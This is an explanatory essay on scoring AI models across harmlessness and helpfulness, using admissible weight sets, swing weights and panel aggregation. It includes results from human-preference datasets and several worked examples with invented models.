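When there are many criteria or many comparisons, an evaluator can use every set of weights that seems reasonable instead of choosing one. Pan and colleagues call this collection the admissible set. One option beats another only if it has the higher total under every weighting in the set. If neither does, the comparison stays undecided.

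Suppose the panel will say only that the exchange rate is between 4 and 12. B scores higher than A across that range, so the evaluator rules out A. C scores higher than B at 4 but lower at 12, so the evaluator reports no winner between B and C.

Checking the corners of the set is enough, because the difference between two totals changes linearly with the weights. If B is ahead at every corner, it is ahead everywhere in the set. This makes the method practical even with many criteria.

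Sahlin and colleagues obtained such a set from one expert in their crayfish project. They started from a fairly good outcome and described others that were each worse on one criterion. The expert thought the loss in feasibility was the worst. He preferred a certain loss on biological impact to a gamble with a 60% chance of the feasibility loss and a 40% chance of no loss. When the chance of the feasibility loss fell to 35%, he preferred the gamble. The biological swing was therefore worth between 35% and 60% as much as the feasibility swing. From similar questions, they found that the cost swing was worth between 4% and 10% as much.

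The probabilities in that project were also uncertain. Three of the six options remained. One was doing nothing, as the managers had done, but removing the crayfish by fishing had the best worst-case outcome.

An evaluator who is unsure only about the weights should compare the options under the same weights each time. Sahlin and colleagues instead calculated the lowest and highest value of each option separately, then dropped any option whose highest value was below another's lowest. They needed this cautious rule because each option changed the chance of success. The invented models score as follows at exchange rates from 6 to 14, with totals in points of fulfilled requests.

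| Model | Total at a rate of 6 | Total at a rate of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 56 |
| B | 73 | 57 |
| C | 72 | 48 |

B's totals run from 57 to 73 and overlap with both A's and C's, so the cautious rule would exclude none of the three. But B is ahead of A and C at rates of 6 and 14, and therefore at every rate between them.

### What the extra verdicts cost

Pan and colleagues measured how often such verdicts match what people choose. They used HUMAINE, the dataset used in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). In it, people compare two AI models on task performance, communication style, quality of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety, then name an overall winner. For each criterion, the dataset records only which model was better or that they tied.

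Clear dominance, where one model is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then allowed any weights between 0.20 and 0.40. This range settles every comparison in which a model wins three criteria and loses one, because even if the lost criterion has a weight of 0.40 and the others 0.20 each, the model still leads by 0.20. When a model wins two criteria, loses one and ties on the fourth, the same weights produce an exact tie, so the comparison stays open.

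This settled 756 more comparisons, raising the settled share to 80.5%. The table shows how often the verdict contradicted the same person's overall choice, leaving out people who called the models equal overall. The last row shows the result if the evaluator goes further and applies equal weights.

| How the criteria split | Verdicts that contradicted the person |
|---|---|
| Clear dominance | 196 of 22,437 (0.9%) |
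| Three against one | 28 of 723 (3.9%) |
| Two against one, with one tie | 263 of 2,002 (13.1%) |

An error rate of 3.9% may be acceptable, but it is more than four times the rate for clear dominance, and pooling can hide it. When Pan and colleagues pooled the new decisions with the old, the overall error rate rose only from 0.87% to 0.97%, well within their 2.5% tolerance. The new decisions alone exceeded that tolerance. An evaluator who adds weights to settle more cases should report the error rate for those cases separately.

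The bounds also need testing. Any lower bound from just over 0.167 to 0.20 gives the same decisions, but a lower bound of 0.21 would also settle all the two-against-one cases in the last row. That would raise the share of settled comparisons to 87.8% and add 263 errors. Few people setting bounds by judgement could justify choosing 0.20 over 0.21.

Pan and colleagues also tried a weight set in which trust, ethics and safety can weigh up to 0.55. It leaves a comparison open when that criterion alone opposes the other three, which happened in 238 of the 756 added cases. By the published counts, the person disagreed with the other three criteria in 14 of 225 such cases (6.2%), compared with 14 of 498 (2.8%) when a different criterion stood alone. So people let safety outweigh the other three more often than they did any other criterion, taken together, but they still sided with the majority about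 94% of the time.

This is weak evidence that people care little about safety. The data show which model was better on safety but not by how much. The difference was probably small in ordinary conversations, so safety should get a small weight under swing weighting.

### Inferring weights from a few choices

A rater who can't state bounds on the weights can choose between examples instead. If one answer is more harmless and another is more helpful by the same amount, a rater who prefers the first must put more weight on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Each further choice rules out more weights.

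Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 raters from MultiPref, a dataset in which people judge pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. For each rater, they took up to four early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, ruled out weights inconsistent with those choices, and used the remaining weights to predict later choices. The method settled 110 more comparisons than clear dominance did. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of these, and the method got 16 of them (15%) wrong, compared with an error rate of 0.7% for clear dominance.

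Asking more questions didn't help. With one comparison per rater, the added verdicts were wrong in 5 of 61 cases, and with up to eight they were wrong in 16 of 95. These counts are small, but they don't suggest that a longer session would fix the problem. For two raters, four choices ruled out every possible set of weights. These raters may have made a mistake, their values may not be additive, or they may have cared more about harm on some prompts than on others. Such a contradiction is useful to an evaluator because it shows that a single weight won't represent the person.

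Four choices between answers give much less information than a swing question with amounts on both sides, so the 15% figure is weak evidence of how well swing weights would predict choices. It does show that weights can fit a person's past choices perfectly and still fail to predict the next ones.

The scores can matter more than the weights. In another test on MultiPref, Pan and colleagues kept the strict dominance rule but replaced each rater's scores on the three criteria with the average of the other three raters' scores. The rule then contradicted the rater's overall choice in 28.8% of the same 2,707 comparisons, up from 0.6%. Using one other rater's scores instead of the average gave nearly the same result. If panel members disagree about which answers count as harmful, agreeing on how to weigh harm against helpfulness will not resolve their disagreement.

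### Combining several people's weights

People can also agree on every score and still disagree about the winner. All four raters agreed on how the criteria conflicted in 23 MultiPref pairs, but in seven of those pairs, raters chose opposite winners. In four of the seven, raters with identical scores on every criterion chose differently. There were no such splits in the pairs without a conflict.

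Evaluators usually handle disagreement by averaging the weights. In an invented panel of three people with exchange rates of 3, 4 and 18, the first two prefer Model C and the third prefers Model A. The panel's result depends on what the evaluator averages.

| What the evaluator combines | Combined exchange rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange rates | 8.3 | B |
| The rates turned upside down (points of harm per point of fulfilled requests) | 4.7 | C |
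| The weights on local scales | 6.3 | B |
| The weights on raw percentages | 4.97 | C |
| The geometric mean of the rates | 6 | B |
| The median rate | 4 | C |

The geometric mean is the cube root of 3 × 4 × 18, which is 6. It and the median are the safest choices here because they give equivalent answers on every scale, whether the ratio is safety weight to helpfulness weight or the reverse. Changing the scale multiplies everyone's ratio by the same factor, so it multiplies the median and the geometric mean by that factor too. The two still differ because the median follows the majority, while the geometric mean also reflects how far the third person's ratio is from the others.

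No formula can decide between those two principles, but the evaluator can show the panel how much each member would lose under each choice. If B wins, the first person loses 2 points of fulfilled requests compared with their favourite, the second loses 1 and the third loses 3. If C wins, the third person loses 16. Most panels would probably accept B on those figures. But adding up losses across people assumes that a point of fulfilled requests is worth the same to each of them, and the panel may not accept that assumption.

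Averaging is harmless when every member's rate falls between 5 and 15, because everyone already chooses B. But if the rates fall on both sides of a break-even point, a published average hides the most important finding, which is that members would choose differently. In the example, nobody on the panel holds the average rate of 6.

Larger groups raise the same problem. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the HUMAINE leaderboard has 174,000 votes comparing 33 models, along with each voter's age, country, ethnicity and politics. The paper examines how often two groups prefer opposite models in the same pair. In the subset it breaks down by ethnic group, the largest group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. A ranking that pools these votes mostly reflects the largest group's preferences, and it would change little even if the smallest group preferred the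 opposite order throughout.

Pooling the groups has advantages. A developer releasing one model to everyone has to make one decision, and a long table of group results lets people pick the one they like. Small groups also give noisy results, so some apparent disagreements between them will be due to chance. A reasonable compromise is to publish one combined result alongside the winner for each group with enough votes to support one, which takes only one line if the groups agree.

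### When a new model arrives

Suppose Model D, which answers 11% of harmful requests and fulfils 90% of legitimate ones, joins the comparison. D can't win, because C fulfils just as many legitimate requests and answers far fewer harmful ones. But on local scales, adding D can still change which model wins.

The harm range has become five times as wide, going from 3%–1% to 11%–1%. The panel member scored the old harm swing at 60 against 100 for the helpfulness swing, so the new harm swing should score 300. The safety weight becomes 300 / 400 = 0.75 and the helpfulness weight 0.25. Keeping the old weights of 0.375 and 0.625 would give very different totals.

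| Model (invented numbers) | Total with the adjusted weights | Total with the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.8625 | 0.806 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The adjusted weights rank the first three models in the same order as before D was added. With the old weights, C ranks first and D ranks above A, even though D answers 11 times as many harmful requests as A. Keeping the old weights lowers the exchange rate from 6 to 1.2, although nobody's view of the trade-off has changed.

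Asking the panel member to adjust the weight by judgement probably wouldn't be enough. C wins if the new harm swing scores below 250. Raising the score from 60 to 250 would require a range sensitivity index of 0.79, slightly higher than the best figure in Fischer's experiments. With the index of 0.62 he found for swing weights, the score would rise only to about 209.

The simplest solution, given earlier, is to drop D before setting the range. That doesn't work if D fulfils 95% of requests, because then no other model is at least as good on both criteria. A fixed reference scale avoids the problem. On the scale where a harmful-answer rate of 3% scores 0 and a rate of 1% scores 100, D scores −400 for safety, and the weights and the other models' scores don't change.

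### Calculating the new weights

On a local scale, the evaluator should calculate the new weights instead of asking for them. The rescaling rule from Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, written out for any number of criteria, is:

$$w_i' = \frac{T_i w_i}{T_1 w_1 + T_2 w_2 + \dots + T_n w_n}$$

Each *T* is the factor by which the value covered by that criterion's range has grown. If D fulfils 95% of legitimate requests, the helpfulness range grows from 20 points to 25, so its *T* is 1.25, while the *T* for harm is 5. The scores of 60 for harm and 100 for helpfulness become 300 and 125, which gives weights of about 0.71 and 0.29.

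When the value function is a straight line, *T* is just the new width divided by the old one. Otherwise, the evaluator takes two levels that both ranges contain and compares the gap between their scores:

$$T = \frac{v(x) - v(y)}{v'(x) - v'(y)}$$

Here *v* is the old value function and *v*′ the new one. Suppose the panel member says that a fall from 11% to 3% is worth three times as much as a fall from 3% to 1%, whereas a linear value function would make it four times. The whole range from 11% to 1% is then worth four times the old swing, so 3% scores 0.75 on the new scale. The gap in value between 3% and 1% was 1 on the old scale and is 0.25 on the new one, so *T* is 4 and the new harm swing scores 240.

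The rule requires the old and new value functions to agree about differences in value wherever they overlap. The evaluator can test this by calculating *T* from several pairs of levels, since each pair should give the same result. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, two of the 40 cases failed badly because the students had redrawn their value functions so differently that the formula moved their weights in the wrong direction.

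The rule also carries over any mistake in the original weight, as with the nuclear waste weights. In *Application of a Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique*, Otway and Edwards (1977) asked ten specialists to weight seven criteria before there were any sites to compare. One specialist invented six sites afterwards. The range for the yearly probability of a serious earthquake went up to 1, a certainty, which Otway and Edwards later called questionable because nobody would propose such a site.

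If the specialists had considered that range, the rule would correctly convert their weights to the narrower one. If they had simply felt that earthquakes were fairly important, their weights did not reflect the range, and the converted weights would be wrong even though the arithmetic was exact. The second case is likely, because Otway and Edwards had collected "importance weights".

### When to ask the panel again

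When a range changes, the new weight can be calculated without asking the panel again if they have already judged what a point is worth across the whole new range. The panel considered only 10 to 30 harmful answers on the invented traffic, and Model D would give 110. At that level they might set a higher exchange rate or want a limit that excludes D, and only they can decide. Since D can't win, the panel needs to judge it only if the scale has to include it.

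The evaluator should also go back to the panel if the new model fails in a new way. For example, a model that gives few harmful answers but occasionally helps with a biological weapon doesn't fit on a scale for ordinary harmful answers. The evaluator should also go back if new evidence affects the trade-off, such as a finding that users who are refused mostly reword the request and get what they wanted.

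If the share of harmful requests changes, updating the weights takes only the earlier conversion between rates and consequences. For example, an exchange rate of 6 when 1 request in 10,000 is harmful becomes about 18 when 3 in 10,000 are, and A then wins instead of B. This makes it worth recording the panel's judgement in consequences as well as in weights.

### What a published score should disclose

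Besides any added premise, Pan and colleagues recommend recording where the criterion scores came from, how the evaluator coded them and which version of the rule was in force. For a score that combines harm and helpfulness, readers need:

- each model's harmful-answer rate and fulfilled-request rate, with the margins of error and the kind of prompts in the test
- who or what decided which answers were harmful, and how often a second judge agreed
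- the worst and best level of each range, the shape of the value functions, and any limits that excluded a model
- the weights, the exact question that produced them, and the number of people who answered it
- the exchange rate in words, with the share of harmful requests it assumes
- the exchange rates at which the winner changes
- the spread of the panel's answers and how the evaluator combined them
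- the date of the weights, and what has changed since the last version

The break-even rates are probably the most useful item and among the rarest. They let a reader who rejects the weights still use the evaluation. Someone who would give up 20,000 legitimate requests to prevent one harmful answer has an exchange rate of about 2 for a service where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and about 20 where 1 in 1,000 is. If the evaluation gives break-even rates of 5 and 15, that reader can see that C is the better choice for the first service and A for the second.

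A short note under the table can report all of this. For the invented example, with a panel of five, it could read: "Model B ranks first. The weights are 0.44 for safety, over harmful-answer rates from 3% to 1%, and 0.56 for helpfulness, over fulfilled-request rates from 70% to 90%, with straight-line scores and no exclusions. Five people answered swing questions and a trade-off check. Their exchange rates ran from 6 to 12, and we used the geometric mean, 8. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, one harmful answer counts as much as about 80,000 unfulfilled requests. C would rank first at exchange rates below 5 and A at exchange rates above 15. We tested each model on 10,000 harmful requests, so the one-point gap between B and C in harmful-answer rate could be 0.4 points wider or narrower."
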